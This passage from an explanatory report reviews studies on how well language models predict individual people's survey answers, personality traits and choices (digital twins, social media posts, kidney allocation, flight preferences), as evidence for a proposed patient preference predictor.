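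The reanalysis covers Twin-2K-500 and the follow-up studies in which the Columbia team tested its twins. It also covers a 2016 American election survey, for which another team had published GPT-3's predictions, and SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments. The SocSci210 predictions come from a small open model that its developers trained on 170 of the experiments, and the reanalysis tests it on the other 40.

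| Dataset and model | Model's accuracy | Baseline's accuracy | Variation in deviations explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia follow-up studies, GPT-4.1 | 75.80 | 76.91 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.65 | 75.56 | 5.3% |
| Election survey, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210, fine-tuned open model | 71.36 | 73.30 | 1.8% |

The accuracy measures differ between datasets, so only the comparison within each row is meaningful. In every row, a predictor that uses no information about the person is more accurate than the language model.

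The models do worse than the baseline mainly because they get the averages wrong. In the follow-up studies, GPT-4.1's average prediction for a question differed from people's average answer by 8.6 points out of 100. The baseline takes its averages from other participants' answers, which the model was not given. With its averages corrected, GPT-4.1 would beat the baseline, but only by roughly 0.7 points. The correction would raise the share of variation explained from 4.4% to 5.7%, and explaining 5.7% of the variation reduces the average error by only about 3%.

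The information the model captures is specific to the person. When Ahn and colleagues matched each participant in a follow-up study with the predictions made for someone else, the share explained fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036% across 10,000 such reshuffles.

### Most of what the model misses is stable

The Twin-2K-500 participants repeated their answers after about four weeks. Across the 49 questions in the main analysis, 61.2% of the variation in deviations was stable, which is the retest ceiling. GPT-4.1-mini's 5.3% is only about 9% of that ceiling, so noise cannot be the main reason for the model's poor result.

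The next table divides the variation into its parts. The last two columns show how much of each stable part a person's earlier answer to the same question recovers, and how much the model's prediction recovers.

| Part of the deviation | Share of the variation | Recovered from the earlier answer | Recovered from GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tendency | 6.4% | 88% | 32% |
| Response to the particular question | 54.8% | 58% | 10% |
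| Noise | 38.8% | | |

The question-specific part is about 8.5 times as large as the general tendency. This is evidence against the idea that a good general description of someone is enough for a model to predict their answer to any question. Even a perfect measure of how high or low a person tends to answer would explain only 6.4% of the variation. To do better, a model needs information relevant to the question.

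The earlier answer does not recover all of the question-specific part because it also contains noise. After removing the general tendency, the stable part makes up 54.8 of the 92.3 points of variation in a single answer, or 59%, close to the 58% that Ahn and colleagues measured. If the noise on separate occasions is unrelated, the average of two earlier answers would recover about 75%.

A person's earlier answer is available only for questions they have already answered. The 58% shows that stable differences between people are large enough to predict, but not that anything in a person's records other than their earlier answers would reveal them.

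### Why policy questions do better

The model's 10% is an average over very different kinds of question. In one part of the survey, participants said whether they supported each of ten policies, and then estimated what percentage of the public supported it. The table shows the question-specific part of the variation for these questions and for the remaining 29, as a percentage of the variation within each group.

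| Questions | Stable | Recovered from the earlier answer | Recovered from GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for ten policies | 55.7 | 38.8 | 13.4 |
| Estimated public support for the same policies | 33.9 | 15.8 | 1.5 |
| The other 29 questions | 49.7 | 25.6 | 0.4 |

The model recovered about a quarter of the stable, question-specific part of people's answers about their own policy views, but less than a hundredth of it for the other 29 questions. People's answers to those 29 questions were almost as stable. Most of the 29 questions come from experiments on judgement, in which participants might choose between a gamble and a sure gain.

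The likely reason is that policy views are closely related to other things in the persona. Someone's general political outlook is good evidence of whether they support more deportations, but neither that nor a personality score helps much in predicting how they will respond to a gamble. Participants rated their own support on a five-point scale but estimated the public's from 0 to 100, so the comparison isn't perfect. Still, the same explanation fits the estimates, since knowing that someone is conservative helps more in predicting what they want than what they think everyone else wants.

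Being about politics does not by itself make a question easy to predict. In the Columbia follow-up studies, the twins did worse on politics than on several other topics. In the election survey, GPT-3's predictions explained 21% of the variation in ideology and 19% in party identification, but only 5% in political interest and 0.05% in patriotism. Patriotism seems much harder to infer than ideology or party. Those two are closely related to each other and to many facts about a person, so a model can usually infer either one from a description that omits it.

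In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) examined which personal details models use to predict someone's answers. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini 31 details about each of 14,000 Europeans, including age, country, health and 21 personal values, and asked for each person's answers to 15 attitude questions. The detail closest in meaning to the question tended to influence the answer most. When they removed the most influential detail from GPT-5-mini's prompt, the next most influential one took its place on 13 of the 15 questions.

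This way of answering works if the closest detail is also the most informative, but it can mislead. Personal values accounted for about a third of what was predictable in people's real answers, compared with more than half in Gemini's answers and about 70% in GPT-5-mini's. The models relied too much on values and too little on other details, especially the country someone lived in.

### Missing information or unused information

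Richer personas do help. In the follow-up studies, GPT-4.1 at its least random setting explained 0.10% of the variation with no persona, 2.19% with demographics, and 4.44% with the full survey record.

A summary of each participant's psychological scores explained 2.50%, hardly more than demographics. At the model's default setting, though, the same summary explained 3.69%, more than the full record's 3.05%. Small differences between ways of writing a persona may therefore depend as much on the model's settings as on the information included.

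The follow-up studies asked each question only once, so nobody has measured their retest ceiling. Ahn and colleagues assume that it matches the 61.2% found in Twin-2K-500, which implies that a model given the full persona captures 9% of the question-specific part. That assumption is uncertain, but even if only 30% of the variation were stable, the model would still capture only about 26% of the question-specific part.

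The model may capture so little because the persona lacks the relevant information or because the model doesn't use it. To gauge what the records contain, Ahn and colleagues trained a ridge regression on them. This standard statistical method predicts each answer from a weighted sum of facts about the person, and keeps the weights small so that chance patterns in the training data have less influence.

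| Dataset | Language model | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia follow-up studies | 4.44% | 9.00% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 5.28% | 15.35% |

The regression had information that the language model lacked. For each question, the researchers fitted the regression to some participants' answers to that question, then tested it on other people. It could therefore pick up which facts about a person go with a particular answer. The language model was given nobody's answers, so it had to rely on whatever it had learned about those connections in training.

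Even so, the regression shows that some of the missing information was in the records. In Twin-2K-500, it predicted about 15 of the 61 stable percentage points from them, while the language model captured about five. The study doesn't establish whether the records lack the information needed to predict the other 46 points or contain it in combinations of facts that a weighted sum can't represent. A better model might recover much of the ten-point difference between the regression and the language model, but there is no evidence yet that any model could recover the 46 points from these records.

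The European survey gives a similar result. A ridge regression using the same 31 details explained 19% of the variation in people's answers (a correlation of 0.44). Gemini's answers correlated with the real person's at only 0.28 and GPT-5-mini's at 0.26, so they explained roughly 7 or 8%. Both methods left most of the variation unexplained, and the language models explained less than half as much as the regression.

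The language models instead gave answers close to the typical one for someone with that profile. Their answers correlated with the regression's prediction at 0.59 and 0.55, more strongly than the real people's answers did. Giving the typical answer is sensible when only the profile is known, because it is the best available guess. But the models also exaggerated the differences between profiles. The 31 details produced 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in their answers as in people's. Such a model gives answers for a religious farmer and a secular student that differ more than those people's answers usually would, and gives nearly the same answers for all religious farmers.

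Asking the model again doesn't reproduce the differences between people who share a profile. When Suchecki and Florès had GPT-5-mini answer for the same people three times, the variation between runs was only 12% of the variation among real people that their profiles don't explain.

### Learning which answers to use

Giving a model a few relevant answers from a person may work better than giving it everything known about them. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) cites two findings that support this. Hwang and colleagues found in 2023 that a person's three past opinions closest in meaning to the new question worked as well as their demographics, ideology and 16 random opinions combined. Another team found that irrelevant details, such as a favourite colour, lowered models' performance by up to 30 percentage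 points on tasks with objectively correct answers.

Selecting a person's past answers by their similarity to the new question has brought only small gains in individual prediction. In the Dutch test by Jia and colleagues, adding the most similar past answers to a summary raised GPT-5.4's exact matches by about one percentage point. Whether the program matched questions by shared words or by meaning made almost no difference. Useful evidence may not resemble the question. For example, an answer about how easily someone spends money could help predict whether they would buy a particular fruit juice, though the two questions share few words.

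Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, therefore had a program learn which evidence to use. They worked with the 40 Twin-2K-500 questions that show a product and a price and ask whether the participant would buy it. The procedure has three steps:

1. A language model reads the purchase questions, without the answers, and proposes traits that might affect them.
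2. For each trait, the program finds the person's relevant survey answers and tests whether adding them to the prompt improves predictions for 20 people and 20 products.
3. The program writes a rule for when each trait should matter and in which direction, and compares different versions of the rule on the same people and products.

Two of the six proposed traits survived the second step: restraint in spending, drawn from four survey answers, and a preference for distinctive brands, drawn from three. One participant, for example, strongly avoided mainstream brands. The model predicted from the full survey record that this person would buy a $12.98 pack of supermarket-brand chicken wings, but when given only the seven answers and the rule, it correctly predicted that they would not.

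The researchers then held the traits and the rule fixed and tested them on 30 new people and 20 new products. Each participant had answered twice, which gave two sets of answers to predict. GPT-5.4-nano predicted 57.3% of the first set and 55.8% of the second correctly when given the full record, and 62.3% and 62.6% when given the seven answers and the rule. The larger GPT-5.4, given the full record, predicted 60.5% and 60.8% correctly. Participants gave the same answer both times in 85.0% of cases.

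A small model did better with seven well-chosen answers than with hundreds. When the researchers replaced the two traits with two that had failed the second step, accuracy fell back to about its level with the full record. This suggests that the choice of evidence mattered, not just the shorter prompt.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from knowing the person. Deng and colleagues also trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests, on the answers of the same 20 people. It received facts about each product and the person's seven survey answers, and it was right 65.8% of the time on the second set, three percentage points better than the language model. But its predictions didn't change when the researchers gave it other people's survey answers, so it was using only the product facts to predict what people tend to buy.

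A second tree, which used a score for each of the two traits instead of the seven separate answers, did benefit from information about the individual. It reached 68.5%, compared with 65.2% after the researchers shuffled the scores among participants. Each person's own scores therefore added about 3.3 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1 to 6. The trees had an advantage over the language model because they learned directly from real purchase answers. The researchers report no shuffled test for the language model, and its new rule may have improved its predictions of what people buy in general as well as its use of personal evidence. Shuffling the seven answers in its prompt among participants would show how much of the improvement came from each.

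The procedure did not work on questions about biases in judgement. None of nine candidate traits made the model detectably more accurate than it was with no information about the person. Decision trees trained on 20 people's answers did slightly worse than predicting those people's average answer to each question. Twenty people may be too few to show which survey answers matter. Repeated answers show that people differ reliably on such questions, but nobody has yet found much in the rest of the survey that predicts how they differ.

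## Predicting a person from their own writing

Few patients have completed a long survey from which a digital twin could be built. Many more have written emails, messages and social media posts, which the basic version of the P4 would use. Such text can reveal a lot about its writer, but a doctor needs to know specifically what the writer would choose.

### Likes, posts and personal facts

Researchers could predict personality from online records well before ChatGPT existed. In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) studied 86,220 volunteers who had filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire. Their computer model predicted the volunteers' scores from their Facebook likes. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own scores, compared with 0.49 for ratings by Facebook friends. According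 to Stanford University's *New Stanford research finds computers are better judges of personality than friends* (2015), the model needed 10 likes to judge personality more accurately than a colleague, 70 for a friend, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse.

The comparison favoured the computer because the friends and relatives answered only ten questions about the person, and because the model had learned from thousands of other people which likes go with which traits.

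Language models can make such inferences without this training. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight facts about each user, including location, age and income. In one example, a user complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 infers that the user lives in Melbourne, where the manoeuvre is common. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time overall, 86% for location, 78% for age and 62.5% for income. After software had removed every place name it could detect, GPT-4 still got about 55% of the locations right.

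These scores cover only facts that the researchers inferred from the comments and were quite certain about. Eight facts about each of 520 people would make 4,160 test cases, but the test had 1,066, and only 40 of them concerned income. The users never supplied correct answers, so the researchers scored the models against their own inferences.

A patient's emails would often not be enough to tell which treatment the patient would want. *GraphProfiler* (2026), a more recent system for inferring personal facts, instructs its model to answer "Unknown" in such cases and not to guess from stereotypes. A predictor of treatment wishes could follow the same rule, though it might then answer "Unknown" for most patients.

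### Filling in a questionnaire as the writer

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model given someone's posts can answer a personality questionnaire as that person would. The study used the public part of MyPersonality, a dataset from a Facebook app whose users took personality tests and shared their data for research. It included the 125 users with at least 25 posts, who wrote an average of about 870 words each.

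The researchers tested GPT-4 and three small open models (Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B). Each model read a user's posts and then rated 60 statements, 12 for each of the five personality traits, from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly". The researchers presented the statements either one at a time or all at once. They turned the ratings into a score from 1 to 5 on each trait and compared it with the user's real score.

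They mainly compared the predictions with a random draw from the scores of more than 130,000 internet users in an older study. They also had each model fill in the questionnaire without seeing any posts, to find its default answers. The table gives the average error for some of the results.

| Trait and model | With posts | Without posts | Random draw | Always guessing the average (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
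| Openness, GPT-4, one at a time | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Openness, Gemma, one at a time | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Agreeableness, GPT-4, one at a time | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Agreeableness, Llama, all at once | 0.68 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Neuroticism, Gemma, all at once | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.60 |

With posts, the models beat the random draw in every row, but that is a weak baseline. A random draw adds its own randomness to the differences between people, so its error is about 40% larger than that of always guessing the average. The last column estimates the error of always guessing the average as about 0.8 standard deviations of the 125 users' scores, which assumes the scores are roughly bell-shaped. None of the models in the table clearly did better than that.

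The posts halved Llama's error on agreeableness, but mostly because its answers without them were so far off. Gemma did slightly better without the posts on both traits. GPT-4 did better with them, by 0.08 and 0.09 points.

The results may slightly understate the accuracy of all the models, because the models filled in a different questionnaire from the one MyPersonality gave its users. Even a perfect imitation of a user might not reproduce the recorded score exactly.

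### People with unusual traits

Average errors can hide large differences between people. GPT-4's average error on openness was 0.50, but its error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the least open quarter. It seems to have described nearly everyone as open. Language models also tend to describe themselves as open. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, three other OpenAI models scored between 4.58 and 4.69 on openness, compared with a human average of 3.98.

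On most traits, the models were most accurate for people near the middle. This is partly unavoidable when the evidence is weak, so a fairer test is whether the posts reduce the error for people with unusual traits. The clearest positive result came from GPT-4 when it answered all the questions at once on agreeableness, where the posts helped most for the least agreeable quarter of users. Llama and Mistral showed partial gains on conscientiousness.

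Di Cursi and colleagues also ran an easier test that replaced the posts with the user's five real trait scores. GPT-4 gave suitable answers on extraversion and neuroticism for people with low, middling and high scores, but did less consistently well on the other three traits. For people at one end of the scale, the small models often gave answers that were too close to typical, even though the prompt included the person's score. Reading the posts better would therefore only partly improve those models' predictions.

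GPT-4 dates from 2023, and Di Cursi and colleagues expect that newer models may do better, particularly with long texts and explicit profiles.

### How much information the posts contain

A correlation across people is the better way to detect weak information about individuals, but Di Cursi and colleagues did not report correlations because they thought the narrow range of scores would make them uninformative. Peters and Matz (2024), in *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, calculated correlations for 1,000 MyPersonality users with 200 posts each. The correlations between GPT-4's ratings and the users' own scores averaged 0.31, and ranged from 0.26 for conscientiousness to 0.33 for openness.

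The two studies are compatible. Information with a correlation of 0.31 can reduce the average error by at most about 5%, or roughly 0.03 points on this scale, which is easy to miss with 125 people. So the posts contain some information about their writers, but too little to predict any one of them accurately.

The studies also report different effects from longer texts. Di Cursi and colleagues gave GPT-4 increasing amounts of the six longest texts, and its error fell for some people and traits, rose for others and often hardly changed. Peters and Matz found that more posts improved the correlations, although the first 20 provided much of the benefit. These results don't necessarily conflict, because six people are too few to reveal a modest average improvement, and extra text can help on average while making predictions worse for some people.

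More recent posts and models haven't produced higher correlations. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro two years of Facebook activity from 1,214 Italians. The combined personality ratings had correlations of 0.13 to 0.23 with people's own scores on a ten-item questionnaire, or 0.18 to 0.31 after correcting for the questionnaire's unreliability.

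Models do better when people talk about their lives in response to a suitable question. For *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) asked 108 people to spend about a minute each day describing the day's most significant event and how they had behaved and felt. Six models, including GPT-5, rated the transcripts for psychological problems such as negative emotion and detachment. The models' averaged ratings had a mean correlation of 0.42 with the participants' own daily reports. A typical participant recorded about 1,800 words in total, roughly half as many as the Facebook users in Peters and Matz's study had written.

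The diaries and the self-reports covered the same days, which probably made the task easier. But in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), a model that could ask follow-up questions also did fairly well, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.58 with a standard questionnaire. The amount people write seems to matter less than what they write about and whether they are asked questions.

Training a model on other people's personality scores may also help. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) used 518 interviews. GPT-5 mini, without special training, made weak and inconsistent predictions. GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned on four fifths of the interviews and their personality scores, reached a correlation of 0.72 for conscientiousness in its better run.

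The improvement is striking, but the participants came from five studies, of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, students and others. Each study asked different interview questions, so the model may have learned to identify a participant's group and predict that group's average score. Testing it on a group left out of its training would show how much this matters. In any case, fine-tuning a P4 on one patient's emails would not provide this kind of training.

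### From a trait to a single decision

To predict a choice from someone's personality, a model has to infer the trait from their writing and then the decision from the trait, whereas identifying the city they live in requires only the first kind of inference. A trait describes how a person tends to behave across many situations, but any single decision also depends on much else. Suppose a trait has a correlation of 0.2 with each of 25 decisions that are otherwise unrelated. Its correlation with their average would be 0.71. Knowing someone's personality can therefore help a lot in predicting how they generally behave but very little in predicting whether they would accept a particular operation.

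A model that has to estimate the trait from posts does even worse. Suppose 500 people are cautious and 500 are bold, and the model classifies 65% of each group correctly. This is a correlation of 0.3, about what Peters and Matz found. Suppose also that 60% of the cautious people would refuse a risky operation, compared with 40% of the bold people, which is a correlation of 0.2.

Of the 500 people whom the model labels cautious, 325 really are, and 195 of those would refuse. The other 175 are bold, and 70 of them would refuse. In total, 265 of the 500 would refuse, or 53%. If the model predicts refusal for everyone it labels cautious and acceptance for everyone else, it will be right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The general rule is:

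correlation of estimate with choice = (correlation of estimate with trait) × (correlation of trait with choice)

Here the correlation is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, which accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in people's choices. If a clear majority would make the same choice, even the three-point gain disappears, because with evidence this weak the best prediction for every person is still the majority's choice.

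The 0.2 figure is an assumption, and the true value will vary with the trait and the decision. It doesn't seem too pessimistic, since a statistical model with access to all the Columbia participants' survey answers, including 19 personality tests, stayed below 0.29 on new questions. Combining traits helps somewhat. Five unrelated traits that each contributed 0.06 would together give a correlation of 0.13.

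The multiplication also assumes that the writing is related to the choice only through the trait. In the example, once we know that someone really is cautious, the model's label must not help us further predict whether they would refuse. The study of Facebook likes shows that this assumption can fail. For some outcomes, the computer's personality scores were better predictors than people's own scores on the questionnaire. The likes must therefore have contained information about those outcomes that the questionnaire didn't measure, perhaps direct signs of a person's politics or habits.

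A patient's writing could be informative in the same way. An email about a grandmother's last weeks on a ventilator may reveal more about the writer's wishes than any estimate of their personality would. How useful personal writing is therefore depends mainly on how often people write such things, which none of these studies measured.

### Posts written for an audience

People choose what to show others, and several critics discussed by Earp and colleagues see this as a problem for a P4 trained on social media. Rahimzadeh points out that many users post only the version of their life they want others to see. Gligorov and Randall add that fear of disapproval affects what patients say in public.

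Some people polish their image online more than others, so a model may mistake a pessimist who posts cheerful pictures for an optimist. More posts from the same account wouldn't correct the mistake, because the person polishes those too. The problem would be easier if everyone looked equally more cheerful online than they were, because a model could learn to subtract the difference.

It is unclear how large this error is. *Is Impression Management Through Status Updates Successful?* cites research in which strangers accurately judged people's openness and conscientiousness from their Facebook profiles, so the profiles can't be pure invention. In the Italian study, however, the two models agreed with each other (correlations of 0.58 to 0.83) far more than with the writers. Apparently, both models inferred similar traits from a person's posts, and these differed from the person's self-image.

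Polished posts are only one possible reason. The models rated people as less agreeable and less conscientious than those people rated themselves, which is the opposite of what flattering posts should produce. People may also flatter themselves on questionnaires, or their posts may leave out times when they are kind or careful.

Earp and colleagues reply that a P4 could use interviews, questionnaires and health records alongside or instead of social media. They also note that people can feel pressure to give socially acceptable answers when they plan their care in advance. They cite evidence that people who feel able to be themselves online post more often and more personally, so a developer might be able to tell whose posts are worth using. Nobody has tested whether this would improve predictions of treatment wishes.

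Using other records is a good solution for patients who agreed to it while they were well. For patients who never gave consent, Earp and colleagues suggest asking a relative for permission or using only public material, such as blogs and social media activity. They accept that a P4 limited to public material may be less accurate. Public writing is also where people have most reason to manage how they appear.

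## Learning from examples of a person's choices

A person's earlier decisions on the same kind of problem are much more direct evidence of what they would choose than an email or a personality score. The game-like app in one version of the P4 would collect such decisions. Predicting from them ought to be the easiest case for a language model, because the prompt can include them.

### Twenty choices about a kidney

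Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Gets the Kidney?* with choices between two patients who need the same kidney. The description gives each patient's age, number of dependent children and daily alcoholic drinks before the diagnosis. Whoever doesn't get the kidney stays on dialysis and will probably die within a year.

The human decisions came from an earlier study by McElfresh and colleagues, in which 132 people each judged 40 pairs of patients with randomly generated details. Dickerson and colleagues showed a language model 20 of one person's decisions, told it to represent that person's values, and asked it to make the other 20 decisions as that person would. They also asked it to predict the same 20 decisions without the examples. People had to choose a patient in one version of the task and could also flip a coin in the other.

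For comparison, the researchers fitted two small conventional models, a decision tree and a neural network, separately to each person's 20 decisions. The table gives the percentage of decisions that each model predicted correctly.

| Model | Forced choice, no examples | Forced choice, 20 examples | Coin flip allowed, no examples | Coin flip allowed, 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5 | 64.2 | 47.2 | 54.3 |
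| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.2 | 64.1 | 51.6 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.9 | 61.0 | 46.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.2 | 58.0 | 44.5 | 47.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.3 | 57.5 | 45.9 | 48.7 |
| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 57.2 | 47.5 | 44.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9 | 54.4 | 48.2 | 43.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.5 | 51.0 | 40.6 | 42.8 |
| Decision tree fitted to the person | | 76.6 | | 71.1 |
| Neural network fitted to the person | | 82.4 | | 76.1 |

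Random guessing would score 50% when people had to choose and 33% when they could flip a coin. Averaged over the eight language models, the examples changed accuracy from 58.6% to 58.4% when people had to choose and from 46.5% to 47.8% when they could flip a coin. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained six or seven points, while DeepSeek-V3 lost about five. Each score rests on 2,640 predictions, so differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance.

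The neural network had no prior information about kidneys, age or alcohol and learned only from the person's 20 decisions, so those decisions must contain enough information to predict about four in five of the rest. The language models had the same decisions in their prompts but, on average, predicted no better than without them.

### How much of the information was personal

Most people favour younger patients and lighter drinkers, so some of what the network learned from one person's choices applies to people in general.

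The respondents all saw different pairs, so there is no average answer to each question to use as a baseline. Models from another part of the study can serve as a substitute. Dickerson and colleagues trained them on the combined decisions of all respondents, 30 from each, then tested them on each person's last ten. These models had no information about whose decision they were predicting, so they could only learn what people in general choose.

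When people had to choose a patient, the pooled neural network was right 76.6% of the time, about six points less than the networks fitted to individuals, which made about a quarter fewer errors. When people could flip a coin instead, the gap was nearly ten points (76.1% for the individual networks and 66.6% for the pooled one), perhaps because some people are much more willing than others to leave such a decision to chance. Fitting a decision tree to each person did not improve accuracy in the forced choice, where the pooled tree scored 77.6%. These comparisons are rough because the test decisions only partly overlap and the pooled models had far more examples.

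On these figures, about three quarters of the gap between the language models and the personal network came from failing to predict what people in general choose, and the rest came from missing what was distinctive about the person. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the one clear success, may have gained six points by learning about the individual, or the examples may just have corrected its predictions of what most people want. Giving it another respondent's 20 decisions would show which explanation is right.

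Language models can learn the task through fine-tuning, which changes their weights. Qwen-3-14B, a small open model, improved from 58.0% to 76.7% after fine-tuning on the pooled decisions, matching the pooled network. But the fine-tuned models were poor at predicting indecision. When they predicted a coin flip, the person had chosen a patient more than 60% of the time, and they missed more than three quarters of people's actual coin flips. This matters for a P4, which should also predict how certain a patient would be.

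### Trading age against health

To see what a fitted model can learn from 20 choices between pairs of patients, suppose that one serious illness counts as much for Eva as 30 extra years of age. In ten of her pairs, one patient is both younger and healthier, and she picks that patient. In the other ten, the younger patient has one more illness than the older one.

| Age difference in years | Eva's choice |
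|---|---|
| 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 | The older, healthier patient |
| 35, 40, 45, 50, 55 | The younger patient |

A logistic regression, one of the simplest conventional models, gives each attribute a weight:

score of A over B = age weight × (B's age − A's age) + illness weight × (B's illnesses − A's illnesses)

The model predicts A if the score is positive and B if it is negative. With Eva's real weights of 1 and 30, a patient who is 20 years younger but has one more illness scores 20 − 30 = −10, so she picks the other patient. The fitting procedure isn't given these weights. It tries some, compares the resulting predictions with the 20 choices and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Any weights that make one illness worth between 25 and 35 years reproduce all 20 choices. On new pairs of the same kind, the model could predict wrongly only when the age difference falls in that range.

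A model that always picks the younger patient is right about the ten easy pairs and five of the hard ones, or 75% of the time. Always picking the healthier patient also scores 75%. Despite these scores, neither rule can distinguish Eva from Frank, for whom an illness counts as only 12 years. Eva and Frank disagree only on the three pairs, out of 20, where the age difference is 15, 20 or 25 years. A model has to use those pairs to tell them apart and to predict either one well.

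Without examples, several language models behave as if one attribute decides everything. In another experiment, Dickerson and colleagues compared language models with 289 people on every pairing of eight patients. The patients were young or old, rare or frequent drinkers, and healthy or in remission from skin cancer. Both DeepSeek models consistently favoured the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always favoured the rare drinker. People as a group put age ahead of drinking, but they could prefer an older patient if the younger one often drank and had had cancer.

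That comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because some of the people may also follow a one-attribute rule, and averaging the choices of people who follow different rules can look like a trade-off between attributes. Moral judgements about kidney allocation vary so much between people that *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) fits a separate model to each participant.

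The flat scores suggest that most language models kept their usual priorities after reading the 20 examples, though accuracy alone can't confirm this. DeepSeek-V3 must have changed some of its answers, since it got worse. One likely reason for the failure is that a prompted model doesn't go through the fitting procedure. Its weights stay fixed while it reads the examples, so it can infer Eva's exchange rate between age and illness only if it learned to make such inferences in earlier training.

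### The best possible guess about a traveller

Unlike the kidney study, the flight task by Qiu and colleagues can show how well a perfect learner would do, because they invented the travellers. For each of the four flight features, a traveller strongly or weakly prefers high or low values, or doesn't care. That makes five possible weights per feature and 624 possible travellers, leaving out the one who cares about nothing.

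The ideal Bayesian updater begins by treating all 624 as equally likely. After each choice, it applies a simple form of Bayes' rule:

new probability of a traveller = old probability × (1 if that traveller would have made this choice, otherwise 0) ÷ total for all travellers

Suppose the traveller picks a direct flight of 4 hours 24 minutes for $750 over a one-stop flight for $370 and a 10-hour, two-stop flight for $100. This rules out anyone who cares only about saving money. The traveller might still want a short flight, a direct flight or even an expensive one, and later choices will separate these possibilities. To make a recommendation, the updater averages the weights of all the possible travellers not yet ruled out and picks the flight that scores highest.

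The researchers tested each model on 100 new sets of three flights after every round. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations; guessing would score 33%. The human participants played the same role as the models for 48 of the travellers.

| Recommender | After one choice | After five choices |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal updater | 58 | 81 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
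| Human participants | 39 | 47 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 42 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 37 |

Five choices gave enough information for 81% accuracy, so the models' low scores can't be due to a lack of evidence. Gemma did no better after 30 rounds than after five, and asking it to think step by step didn't help either.

To recommend a flight, a model has to infer what the traveller wants and then work out which flight fits best. Gemma had trouble with both steps. When Qiu and colleagues described the updater's estimate of the traveller's preferences in the prompt, Gemma still recommended the right flight only 38% of the time. They also asked the models to estimate how much the traveller cared about each feature, then calculated the recommendation from those estimates outside the model. This raised Gemma's accuracy from 37% to 48% and Gemini's from 51% to 57%, so the models had learned something about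 the traveller that they weren't using when they recommended a flight directly.

### Why educated guesses teach better than right answers

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three small models on 6,240 five-round conversations in which the ideal updater made the recommendations, a method they call Bayesian teaching. After five choices, the trained Gemma was right 76% of the time, close to the updater's 81%. When Gemma was trained on the travellers' true choices instead, it was right only 61% of the time.

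Training a model on the updater's guesses works better than training it on the person's true choices, even though the guesses are often wrong. In the first round, the true choice depends on preferences that nothing has yet revealed, so a model trained to give it learns partly from answers it had no way to infer. The updater's guess, by contrast, is always the one that the evidence supports. The mistakes themselves don't help. When the researchers replaced 40% of the true choices with random wrong ones, the trained model reached only 45% accuracy.

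Tsvilodub and colleagues used a simple statistical method to read each trained model's estimate of the traveller's preferences from its internal activity, then put that estimate into the updater's formula. Agreement with the updater rose from 69% to 78% for the model trained on true choices, so that model held information it did not fully use. Agreement rose only from 84% to 86% for the model trained on the updater's guesses.

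Training only on flights also improved Gemma's accuracy on other tasks, from 37% to 66% on hotels and from 54% to 73% on real products from an online shop. This is encouraging for medicine, where nobody could list every possible set of preferences and calculate the ideal answer. However, choosing a flight is much more like choosing a hotel or a shirt than like deciding about a feeding tube.

### Real people are easier to guess and harder to learn

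Simulated travellers are as likely to want expensive flights as cheap ones, unlike real people. Qiu and colleagues asked 500 people to rate their own preferences and then choose a flight from each of five sets. The untrained Gemma predicted these people's choices correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 37% for simulated travellers, but it didn't improve as it saw more of a person's choices. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. For real people, such a rule works much like the average-answer baseline.

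The untrained model did worse the further a simulated traveller's preferences were from its own default assumptions. This shows that it had not learned people's tastes, although tests on real people alone might have suggested that it had. After Bayesian teaching, accuracy no longer fell with this distance, and with real people it rose as the model saw more choices.

The trained models were still less accurate with real people than with simulated ones, mainly because people are inconsistent. Their choices matched their stated preferences only 60% of the time. This is a particular problem for the ideal updater, which assumes that people never make mistakes. A single careless choice makes it permanently rule out the person's true preferences. The trained language models were less affected by such mistakes and predicted real people's choices better than the updater did.

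### Newer models and a possible division of labour

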